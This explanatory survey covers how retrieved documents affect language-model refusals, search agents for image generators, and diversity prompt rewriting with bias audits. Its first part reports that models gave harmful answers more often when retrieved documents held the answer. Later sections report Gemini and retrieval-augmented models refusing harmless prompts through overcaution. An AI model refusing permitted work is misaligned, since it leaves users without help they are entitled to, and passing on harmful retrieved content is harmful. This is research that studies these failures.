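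The classifiers did not flag some accurate responses because the responses described historical events or non-violent crimes. Other unflagged responses said the information was for educational purposes and then went into detail. The measures can also disagree in the other direction, because dangerous advice from a model's own knowledge counts as inaccurate if it does not match the reference answer.

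The classifiers agreed only moderately. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two classifiers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at random at its own rate. Llama Guard flagged 14.1 per cent of responses and WildGuard 19.6 per cent, so pₑ is 0.141 × 0.196 + 0.859 × 0.804, or about 0.72. Their kappa of 0.66 corresponds to agreement on about 90 per cent of responses. Most responses were easy cases that neither classifier flagged, which raises this percentage. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

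Much of the disagreement between classifiers depends on the subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 per cent of responses about fraud and scams, while WildGuard flagged 16.2 per cent. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud fits none of these well. A single classifier could therefore make a system look safe by overlooking a whole category. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the overall trends were similar across classifiers.

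### Length, topic and the answer itself

All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. Length alone did not weaken refusals here. This counts against one explanation of the earlier findings, that any long text makes the input too unlike the short prompts used in safety training.

The test does not rule out an effect of length in much longer prompts, since each document was capped at 12,000 characters and some of the random ones were far shorter. The instructions also changed, from using the model's own knowledge when there were no documents to using only the documents when there were some. A model that follows the second instruction cannot answer a question about a crime from documents about gardening, so some of the apparent safety comes from following instructions.

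With documents on the same topic, judged harmfulness was about the same as without documents, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. It was slightly higher but still very low for Phi-4, and clearly higher for Qwen. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9 to 17.3 per cent, so its extra harmful responses probably consisted mostly of general advice from learned knowledge. In one example about chemical weapons, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the details but still offered a list of considerations. With random documents, it only noted that the details were missing.

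This effect is weaker than the one An and colleagues found with safe documents, possibly because the questions differ. Theirs included open-ended requests for guides and speeches, which a model can fill out from general knowledge, whereas the newer benchmark's questions require particular facts. The two studies also used different models, and the newer one had a stricter check that the topical documents did not contain the answer.

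Experiments with real web pages also suggest that topic matters. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with pages that ranged from warnings against the act to material that would help someone commit it. They scored the responses of eight open models from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with off-topic pages, 2.25 with pages that argued against the act and 2.91 with the most helpful pages. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words but kept the warnings, the models went back to refusing.

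Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, where they describe the loss of safety as largely independent of what a system retrieves. Llama 3.2 refused 82 per cent of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 65 per cent when it could search Wikipedia. A safety instruction raised this only to 75 per cent. A single document caused most of the drop, and better search results did not make it worse. But these systems searched for material related to the request, and the study did not test deliberately irrelevant documents. Its results show that the quality of relevant documents matters little, so random ones may still do no harm.

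### Refusing and failing to find an answer

A model may decline a harmful request because it should not answer or because it cannot. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification of refusals on this distinction. Many safety tests count every refusal as a success, whatever the reason.

Retrieval can change the reason a model gives for refusing. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, refusals for lack of information generally became more common when documents on the same topic were supplied, and still more common with random documents. Without documents, Phi-4 declined a question about causing deaths because the subject was harmful, and it suggested where to seek support. When given random documents, it said that the documents were about gardening and didn't mention the subject.

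Both responses are harmless, but the second offers no protection once the system retrieves a document containing the answer, which could happen if a user rephrases the question or the operator adds files to the database. That response also doesn't indicate to the user that the request is dangerous. The condition with the answer present is therefore the fairest test of refusals, because missing information cannot be the reason a model declines there.

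The two kinds of refusal also differ inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of small open models on matched questions. Both kinds of refusal moved the states in broadly similar directions, but they diverged in later layers. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A signal that the model lacks an answer is therefore a weak indicator of whether the request is harmful.

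A missing answer does not reliably stop a model from responding either. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested models on questions that had no answer, using a search tool that could decline and explain why. With the explanation, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than three times as often, and their invented answers fell by 84 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. The result shows that a more capable model may fall back on what it already knows when a search finds nothing. It does not show that the newer models would ignore their safety training, because the questions were not harmful. Flawed documents cause similar problems. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that even leading models chose correctly between answering and refusing in less than half of cases involving several documents.

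Counting the two kinds of refusal is error-prone. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to sort refusals, and its labels matched those of human checkers about 85 per cent of the time. Most mismatches involved responses that first expressed regret about the lack of documents and then answered from general knowledge. The checkers did not count these as refusals.

Retrieved text can also cause unwanted refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that refuse harmless questions because the retrieved documents include a harmful passage. Output filters may catch some of the dangerous answers, but *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved text changed the filters' classifications in 8.4 per cent of cases.

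### From small models to products

The benchmark covers only small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial ones because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They also ran each test only once, in English, and without the safety instructions and filters that a real product would probably have.

The effect seems to vary widely between commercial models. GPT-4o became about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer when it received safe documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages that argued against the harmful act raised the score by 0.61 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash but by less than 0.1 in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model. All of these models are older than those on sale in late 2026, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

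The benchmark's documents come from Wikipedia, which limits what the results show about actual harm. Anyone can read the articles, so a model that repeats them reveals little that a determined person could not find. But the benchmark measures whether a model will pass on dangerous information from the documents it is given, and a company's private files may contain information that is much harder to obtain elsewhere.

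## Image generators that search the web before drawing

Image generators lack training data on a product released last week, just as language models lack it on this morning's news. Retrieved text helps a language model directly, but a written description seldom specifies the exact shape of a bottle or the pattern of a football kit. Some systems therefore search for pictures as well as text and give both to the generator.

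Some commercial image generators already search the web before drawing. Google's image model Nano Banana 2 uses current information and images from web search, according to the company's *Nano Banana 2*. Google's documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, includes a prompt that tells the model to look up pictures of a resplendent quetzal, a tropical bird, before drawing one. The image search cannot look up pictures of people, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI's generator can also search the web first, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.

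### From the request to the picture

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, write the procedure as two functions:

(p̂, R) = π(p; W)

image = G(p̂, R)

Here p is the user's request and W is the web. The search agent π is a model that can read text and pictures and call search tools. It rewrites the request as a prompt p̂ and finds a set of reference pictures R, and the generator G makes the image from both.

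Suppose someone asks for a scene with a soft drink's 2026 Zero Sugar bottle, an example from Li and colleagues. An agent that immediately searched for pictures could run into three difficulties:

- *Temporal novelty*: few pictures of the new bottle exist yet, and search engines may not have indexed them.
- *Semantic crowding*: the results also include last year's bottle and other drinks from the same range.
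- *Spatial entanglement*: the available photographs show the bottle among other objects, which the generator tends to copy into its own picture.

Li and colleagues respond with three steps, called Locate, Corroborate and Isolate. The agent first searches only for text, and finds in the official announcement that the new bottle has a black cap and an updated label. It then uses these details to make the image search more precise and to check the results.

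The agent then searches for images and checks each picture, its title and its source page against the details it has gathered. If several pictures pass, it checks whether they agree. If none passes, it goes back to the text search. In the example, the best picture shows the whole range, including cans and glass bottles. The agent crops the picture to the right bottle and sends the crop to the generator with the rewritten prompt.

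Some agents keep working after the generator has drawn a picture. *ToolArtist* (2026) instructs its agent to review each picture carefully and not to stop after the first. This adds a check on the output, but each new attempt needs another run of the generator.

### Savanna: requests from last month's news

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called Savanna from 500 requests based on news from July 2026. A program picked out things that had just appeared in the news, searched for pictures of each, and calculated

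confusion = 1 − (correct pictures / all pictures)

For a T-shirt that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup, six of the eight results were correct, which gives a confusion of 0.25. The program rejected the T-shirt as too easy and chose a face-shaped bag from the same photographs, for which only two results were correct and the confusion was 0.75. Savanna contains only requests with a confusion of at least 0.5, so its scores measure performance on deliberately hard cases rather than in average use.

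The search score is the percentage of requests for which the agent finds a correct and usable reference. The generation score for each picture is

100 × (0.8 × identity + 0.2 × context)

Identity is 1 if the picture shows the right thing, 0.2 if it is partly right and 0 if it is wrong. Context is the share of the scene's requirements that the picture meets. A perfect scene with the wrong bottle scores 20. A model judges the pictures, and on a sample of 100 images it agreed with people on 98 per cent of judgments about references and identity.

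| Search agent | Search score | Generation score with Qwen-Image-Edit | Generation score with Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro's built-in search | – | – | 26.1 |
| Unify-Agent | 23.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| SCOPE with GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 37.3 | 47.6 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2 | 46.8 | 58.9 |

SCOPE adds tools and instructions to an existing model, here GPT-6 Astra, without extra training. It was the best untrained agent but found a correct reference for only about half of the requests. Ranger-8B is a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, that Li and colleagues trained to follow their three steps.

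If Nano Banana Pro met 90 per cent of the scene requirements, context alone would account for 18 of its 26.1 points. The other 8.1 points, out of a possible 80, would mean an average identity score of only 0.10. On the same assumption, Ranger's references raised identity to 0.51. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gen-Searcher* that Nano Banana Pro's own search retrieves text but no pictures, which is a likely reason for its low score. Nano Banana 2, which can search for images, scored 34.9, though it is also a newer model.

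A better generator cannot make up for a wrong reference. Unify-Agent found few correct references, and its score stayed low even with Nano Banana Pro. With Ranger's references, the open model Qwen-Image-Edit scored almost as high as the best rival agent did with Nano Banana Pro. A generator can still get the picture wrong when the reference is correct, since Qwen-Image-Edit and Nano Banana Pro scored 12 points apart with the same references from Ranger.

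### Why Ranger did better

Li and colleagues tested each step separately. After its text search, Ranger's first image search had a recall of 71.7 per cent within the first four results. GPT-5.1, working straight from the request, reached 66.0 per cent, and the untrained model Ranger is based on reached 54.4 per cent. On the group of requests with the most confusing results, Ranger's search score was 56.4, compared with about 40 for two agents built on leading models.

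Cropping helped less, raising the identity score by 6.3 points with Qwen-Image-Edit and 3.8 with Nano Banana Pro on the 102 requests for which Ranger cropped a picture. In one case, Qwen-Image-Edit gave a face-shaped bag prominent eyebrows and oversized features when working from the whole photograph, but drew a flatter face with smaller eyes from the crop. The whole photograph showed the right bag, so an operator could not have predicted the result just by checking that the reference was correct.

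How recently a product was released seems to matter less than whether it is confused with similar ones. In image searches for 50 newly released things, 68 per cent returned at least one correct picture among the top eight results on the first day, and 80 per cent did after a week. Waiting therefore helps a little, but the results still include pictures of older versions.

It is less clear how much of Ranger's lead comes from training. Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro solve requests with the three steps, then trained Ranger on 15,119 of its successful searches. Their comparison does not include a leading model that follows the same steps without training, so the procedure might account for much of the gain. Ranger was also trained on requests from the same program that produced Savanna, though they were based on earlier news. On KnowGen, a benchmark from another team, Ranger's lead over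 the next-best open agent shrank to 1.4 points (27.75 against 26.35).

### Search can spoil an easy picture

Savanna contains only requests that need a search, whereas ordinary users also ask for teapots and sunsets. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, studied requests from a commercial image platform and sorted the failures into twelve categories:

- recent events
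- current information
- named characters and people
- concepts and symbols
- historical facts
- cultural detail
- software screens
- data charts
- lettering
- complex composites
- vague or abstract requests
- requests that require implicit reasoning.

What an image generator needs to retrieve depends on what information it lacks. It needs a picture to draw the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo, but names and dates to draw a timeline of Chinese dynasties.

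The team extracted 31,537 visual entities from the requests, and 93.1 per cent of them appeared in only one prompt. A generator trained on past requests would therefore lack many of the things people ask for next. The percentage partly reflects the sample size, since some entities that appear once among thousands of requests would recur among millions, but a larger sample would also add new rare ones.

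From this material Wang and colleagues built SearchGen-Bench, with 651 requests that need outside knowledge and 100 that generators already handle well. A model scores each picture from 0 to 100 on correct content and visual quality. Qwen-Image scored 67.4 on the easy requests and 27.9 on those that need outside knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored about 71 on both. Wang and colleagues credit GPT-Image-2's result to built-in search, but note that public documentation does not specify what such services do internally. GPT-Image-2 scored only 26.4 on Savanna. The two results are compatible because Savanna uses things that are only days old and easy to confuse, and bases 80 per cent of the score on identity.

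Wang and colleagues then tried two ways of adding search. In blind search, an agent tried to fill every gap it could identify by searching. In selective search, a stronger agent looked up only what seemed important. The table shows the scores for Qwen-Image-2.

| Type of request | No search | Blind search | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already handled well | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Needs pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
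| Needs text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Blind search helped with the hard requests but lowered scores on the easy ones by ten points. Wang and colleagues found that a needless reference can override something the generator would have drawn correctly, and that the generator can treat a reference as a template and copy its background, lighting and layout. The open generators they tested could not reliably ignore the irrelevant parts of a reference.

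The selective column makes search look better than it should, because for each request the agent made one picture with search and one without, then chose the better one. An agent that can always keep the picture made without search should rarely do worse than no search, but it has to generate two pictures for each request.

### Deciding what to look up

To avoid this damage without drawing everything twice, Wang and colleagues trained an agent with 8 billion weights to work in three stages. In the first, it lists knowledge the generator may lack and rates how important each gap is. It searches only for gaps it rates critical or important, with at most three queries. For example, it searches for the Shanghai Tower, because generators often get the spiral façade wrong, but not for a blue and white porcelain teapot.

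In the second stage, the agent selects the reference that fills the gap and contains the least irrelevant material. In the third, it rewrites the prompt to specify what the generator should borrow from that reference. For an image of a polar bear in the Sahara beside a dead acacia, the agent instructs the generator to take the branches, bark and sunlight from the reference and to create the bear and the dunes itself.

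Whether a search is worthwhile depends on the generator. Wang and colleagues define a generator's *knowledge boundary* by comparing the average quality of its pictures with and without a search for a given piece of knowledge. If the search improves quality by less than a small amount ε, the knowledge lies inside the boundary. Otherwise, the prompt needs to include it.

Suppose image quality is scored from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02. If a search raises the score for a familiar flag from 0.80 to 0.81, the flag is inside the boundary because the gain is less than ε. A new mascot whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.55 is outside it. Training the generator on pictures of the mascot might raise the mascot's score without a search to 0.54, which would bring it inside the boundary and make the search unnecessary.

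This definition measures how much searching helps rather than the generator's knowledge. If a search finds nothing useful about an obscure shrine, quality stays at 0.20 with or without the search, so the shrine counts as inside the boundary even though the generator cannot draw it.

Wang and colleagues trained the generator first and the agent second. The generator drew several pictures from each search-enriched prompt, and training made it favour the best over the worst. The agent then learned from its own searches that had led the improved generator to produce better-than-average pictures. Researchers call the result adaptive search. The table gives the scores for Flux.2-Klein-4B, a generator with 4 billion weights, before and after its training. A "blind" agent follows the three stages but has not learned what this generator can already draw.

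| Generator | Search | Easy requests | Requests that need knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| Original | Blind | 54.6 | 26.4 |
| Original | Adaptive | 54.6 | 26.8 |
| Trained | None | 49.9 | 25.0 |
| Trained | Blind | 54.0 | 29.2 |
| Trained | Adaptive | 56.9 | 31.8 |

Adaptive search with the trained generator did best. The same generator with Gemini 3 Flash as its search agent came slightly behind, scoring 31.2 on the requests that need knowledge. Even the "blind" agent improved the easy pictures this time. This suggests that unnecessary searches don't always do harm, and that the damage in the earlier test came from careless searching and poor use of the results.

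The figures only weakly support the claim that training moved the boundary outward. Without search, the trained generator gained 0.9 points on the requests that need knowledge and lost 1.1 on the easy ones. With blind search, the same training added 2.8 points on the requests that need knowledge. Training apparently taught the generator more about using references than about the things they depict.

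With the original generator, adaptive search was only 0.4 points better than blind search on the requests that need knowledge. The agent had learned its search policy for the trained generator, so this small difference fits the idea that the best policy depends on the generator. But it also means most of the gain from 24.1 to 31.8 required changing the generator's weights, which goes beyond surface-level control.

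### Earlier agents

Son, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *World-to-Image*, built a system of agents that needs no training. It draws a first picture from the original request, and a language model grades the result. A coordinating agent then decides whether to rewrite the prompt, fetch reference pictures or do both, and the generator draws a new picture. The loop runs twice by default. All the agents use GPT-4o.

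This system's coordinating agent examines each picture before choosing the next change. *Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the system among those that only prepare the generator's input, but it fits better in the paper's category for systems that adapt to results.

Son and colleagues tested this method on 100 requests that combined unusual concepts or referred to events and people from after 2024. On its own, the generator scored 75.5 out of 100 for accuracy. Rewriting the prompt raised the score to 76.4, and adding reference pictures alone raised it to 79.7. Doing both raised it to 86.8, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The pictures show what the subject looks like, and the text specifies what to do with it. Without the text, the generator can rely too heavily on the reference.

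These scores are hard to compare with Savanna's. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, still scored 67.3 for accuracy, which suggests that the grader was lenient about whether the picture showed the right thing. Savanna's judge compares every picture with a real photograph.

Feng and colleagues describe Gen-Searcher as the first attempt to train a search agent for image generation. On KnowGen, their own benchmark, Qwen-Image scored 14.98 without search and 22.91 with an untrained agent that followed written instructions. Training the same agent on examples of good searches raised the score to 28.15, and further training by trial and error raised it to 31.52. The untrained agent accounted for nearly half of the total gain.

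In the trial-and-error stage, Feng and colleagues rewarded the agent partly for the finished picture and partly for the information in its rewritten prompt. Rewarding the picture alone would have been unreliable because Qwen-Image sometimes drew a bad picture from correct information. Removing either part of the reward lowered the final score by about two points.

Gen-Searcher raised Nano Banana Pro's KnowGen score only from 50.38 to 53.30. Visual details improved, but the accuracy of text in the images hardly changed, probably because the model could already search for text. KnowGen may also favour Nano Banana Pro because it drew the reference images that the judge uses for comparison.

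### Training the agent instead of the generator

The four agents differ in how much work they may do for each request and how much training they need.

| Agent | Limit or default per request | Training |
|---|---|---|
| World-To-Image | Two rounds, so up to three pictures | None |
| Gen-Searcher | Ten turns, with up to five images returned in each | About a day, with up to 32 graphics processors |
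| SearchGen's agent | Three search queries | About 64 processor-hours, plus 192 for the generator |
| Ranger-8B | Eight tool calls, with up to five images per image search | Eight processors and 15,119 example searches |

The limits are not directly comparable. For example, a single text search by Ranger can contain three queries, and every agent also has to read its results. The table also leaves out the tool calls made for training. If Gemini had used all eight calls in each of the 15,119 searches that Li and colleagues kept, it would have made about 121,000 calls, not counting rejected attempts.

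A trained search agent still counts as surface-level control of the image generator because the two are separate networks. Training changes only the agent's weights, and the generator just receives a different prompt and a set of pictures. But Prasad and colleagues rate such control as "low cost", which fits World-To-Image better than it fits Ranger or Gen-Searcher because World-To-Image needs no training.

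Because the search agent is separate from the generator, it can work with a generator whose weights the agent's developers cannot access. Feng and colleagues trained Gen-Searcher with Qwen-Image, then attached it to ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 without further training. Seedream's score on KnowGen rose from 31.01 to 47.29, almost the same gain as Qwen-Image's.

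## DALL·E and Gemini: rewriting image prompts for diversity

Operators rewrite image prompts for diversity because a generator seldom draws a female doctor or a male nurse unless the prompt specifies one, even though it can draw both well enough. Web search addresses a different fault by helping the generator draw things missing from its training data.

### Defaults learned from training

The prompt "a portrait of a doctor" doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show all three. The generator fills these in with combinations that were common in its training data, and the resulting pictures can be more skewed than real life. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, with US workforce figures. The models under-represented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, and the largest gaps were in occupations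 with nearly equal numbers of men and women.

Developers can make such skews worse by accident. When OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data, the resulting models sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Women appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual images, so the filter removed more images of women.

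Any one picture of a male doctor is acceptable, so an output filter that checks one picture at a time cannot detect that a generator draws too few women across many pictures. Prompt rewriting can reduce this bias by varying the description of the doctor from one request to the next. Suppose a generator draws women for 10 per cent of doctor prompts. A program adds a description to three quarters of these prompts, and half of the descriptions specify a woman. If the generator follows them, the share of women rises to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 per cent.

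Prasad and colleagues would call the original skew a distributional error, which they list in their table as an error that surface methods cannot fix. Rewriting prompts can still correct the images, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the skew returns as soon as the operator removes the instruction.

### OpenAI's changes to DALL·E

In July 2022 OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* a technique that it applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. The announcement did not explain the technique or give the underlying percentages, so the increase could have been from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96.

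On the same day, Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, said that the updated model followed his prompts less accurately than before. NBC News' *No quick fix* reported that other users had the same problem and suspected that the diversity technique was causing it.

OpenAI was much more open about DALL·E 3. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the language model GPT-4 turned a user's request into a more detailed prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then changed GPT-4's instructions so that it described people in more varied ways. For example, a request for a portrait of a veterinarian became several scenes with different people.

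The added details can affect more than the person they describe. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt called a guitarist Asian but did not describe the violinist beside him, and the generator made her look Asian too, but this did not happen when the prompt called the guitarist African. In another example, adding "Japanese" to the description of an old man in a park changed both the man and the background.

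The system also has to recognise which prompts need a description, and like a filter it can make two kinds of error. It sometimes rewrote prompts that it should have left alone. In a scene about tiny potato kings, for example, it placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. It also missed some prompts that needed a description, and could miss a request for two bank workers holding signs that read "we the people".

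OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well the rewritten prompts met its own standard. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Changing GPT-4's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewrite raised it to 75.3 with GPT-4, or 77.1 with a specially trained GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have added delay and complexity.

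### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chat app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 image model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Google paused Gemini's image generation of people on 22 February (Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*). In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai called some of the app's responses "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

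Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the problem the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, but its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

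Many reporters and users inferred that Gemini was secretly adding diversity terms to prompts, as DALL·E 3 did. The inference is plausible, since the pictures fit it and OpenAI's documents show that the method was in use elsewhere, but Google's account neither confirms it nor rules it out. Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting in his post. He wrote only that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean training the model further or editing its instructions. OpenAI used the same word for changes to a system prompt. Michigan Public changed the word to "fine-tuned" in its report, which usually means further training. Hidden diversity terms would not by themselves explain Gemini's refusals.

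### The factuality tax

Later that year, Wan, Wu and colleagues measured how much diversity instructions distort pictures of historical groups (*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024). Google had switched off the feature in Gemini, so the researchers tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 instead.

Their benchmark has 756 items, each pairing a historical event with a group who took part in it. GPT-4o searched Wikipedia to label which races or genders each group included. Two people checked a sample and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct. The researchers asked for a picture of each group, first without a diversity instruction and then with one of two. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other was less direct and added the condition "if all individuals can be" members of the group regardless of skin colour or race. Both also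 had versions for gender.

A classifier then sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups or two genders. Accuracy is the share of possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. For example, if everyone in a historical group was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes one racial group and leaves out four, but has two excess groups. Its accuracy is 5/7, or 71 per cent.

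The table gives the DALL·E 3 results for the indirect instruction. The last column converts the paper's percentages into numbers of groups.

| Prompt | Accuracy on race (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Excess racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9 | 78.4 | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4 | 69.7 | 2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 62.9 | 71.8 | 1.6 |
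| With facts recalled by a language model | 60.9 | 78.1 | 1.8 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5 | 79.3 | 1.0 |

The instruction lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by between eight and nine points on both race and gender. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, from 63.7 to 60.8 per cent. But DALL·E 3 showed too many racial groups even without the instruction, and the instruction made this worse. Some of the measured error may come from the classifier, which can misjudge generated faces.

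Averaged over the two instructions, 54.7 per cent of the race items became more diverse. About two thirds of those became less accurate, and the rest did not.

Wan and colleagues first tried to restore the lost accuracy by having a language model reason step by step before it wrote the image prompt. This recovered most of the loss on race, and nearly all of it with the direct instruction (64.8 per cent). On gender it recovered only about two of the nearly nine lost points. The researchers attribute this failure to the reasoning still being directed at diversity, as the prompt asked. Even when the model worked out that only men had taken part in an event, it could go on to plan how to add women.

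The gender results for the direct instruction don't help settle the matter, because the paper prints the same four figures for both generators, which is probably a copying error.

Retrieval worked better. A program searched Wikipedia for documents about who had taken part, and a language model turned them into explicit instructions for the picture. Accuracy on race rose to 69.5 per cent with the indirect diversity instruction and 68.6 per cent with the direct one, both higher than with no diversity instruction. Facts from the language model's own training worked about as well on gender but were less reliable on race.

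These figures probably overstate how well retrieval works, because the researchers used the same Wikipedia search method to create the correct answers. They show that DALL·E 3 could follow historical facts when given them, but are weaker evidence about events that Wikipedia covers poorly, where the search might return nothing useful about the participants.

### FairRAG: portraits instead of descriptions

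Variety can also come from retrieval. In *FairRAG*, Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a photograph of a real person with each prompt, choosing the photographs so that the people varied from picture to picture.

Their program starts with a request such as "photo of an engineer" and adds "with any age, gender, skin tone". It uses CLIP embeddings to find the 250 closest matches in a database of 330,777 photographs, then picks 20 of them. Simply taking the 20 closest would reproduce the biases of the database, so the program gives each combination g of age, gender and skin tone a weight:

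w(g) = 1 / Σₐ (mₐ / nₐ)

The sum runs over the three attributes. For each one, mₐ is the number of different combinations found that share g's value, and nₐ is the number of possible values, which is six for age, two for gender and ten for skin tone. Suppose a young, light-skinned man's age, gender and skin tone occur 12, 30 and 15 times. His weight is 1 / (2 + 15 + 1.5), or 0.054. An old, dark-skinned woman whose values occur 3, 10 and 2 times gets 1 / (0.5 + 5 + 0.2), or 0.175, so the program is more than three times as likely to choose her combination.

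A small layer converts each chosen photograph into an extra token for the prompt. The generator's weights do not change, so the method is close to surface-level control, although it requires training the layer first.

The researchers tested 80 prompts about occupations and other roles. They scored diversity by normalised entropy, where pᵢ is the share of pictures in group i and n is the number of groups:

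D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

The score is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. For gender, 19 men and one woman would score 0.29, and 15 men and five women would score 0.81. Stable Diffusion scored 0.27 on gender and FairRAG scored 0.80, so the improvement was roughly like going from one woman in 20 people to five.

The table gives the scores for age, gender and skin tone combined. It also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. A lower FID is better.

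| Method | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.188 | 85.3 |
| Indirect diversity instruction | 0.333 | 93.9 |
| Explicit descriptions of people in the prompt | 0.341 | 74.1 |
| Retrieved photographs without balancing | 0.374 | 49.4 |
| FairRAG | 0.438 | 51.8 |

Adding explicit descriptions to the prompt, which resembles DALL·E 3's rewriting, gave about 60 per cent of FairRAG's gain in diversity without a database or a trained layer. Retrieving photographs without balancing them scored only 0.033 higher on diversity than the descriptions did, and FairRAG's balancing steps added another 0.064. Balancing slightly worsened the FID, but both retrieval methods produced much more realistic pictures than any change to the prompt's wording.

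Shrestha and colleagues report that generating a picture with FairRAG took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. FairRAG still drew some deformed hands and small faces, and it works only for pictures of people. It also doesn't check whether variety suits the request, so it could fetch varied portraits for the Founding Fathers as readily as for an engineer.

### Bias in current generators

Newer models have since overtaken those used in all these experiments. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the result as significantly more capable than the DALL·E series. Audits of newer generators still find strong defaults.

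Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial models for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. An automatic classifier labelled 93.7 per cent of the people from Google's Nano Banana as women and 70.6 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. It labelled about 96 per cent of the people from each model as white. GPT Image 1.5 drew men for 99.2 per cent of the requests for "a human being" but 27.5 per cent of those for "someone". Balestrio used the developer versions of the models, and consumer apps could add their own instructions.

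Averages can hide such skews. Together the two models drew 61.5 per cent women, which looks fairly balanced, but neither model was close to balanced on its own. This may be one reason audits have reached different conclusions about gender. *BiasIG* (2026) found modern models relatively balanced on sex but weak on racial diversity, whereas *Newer Is Not Fairer* found a strong skew towards men and no steady improvement. One Stable Diffusion model, SDXL, was more skewed than both an older version and a newer one.

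Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared images from three generators with US census data, using 150 prompts that specified an occupation, a place or a surname. They measured disparity as half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the images and its share in the census data. If an occupation is 60 per cent white, 20 per cent Black and 20 per cent Hispanic, and the images are 90, 0 and 10 per cent, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.30.

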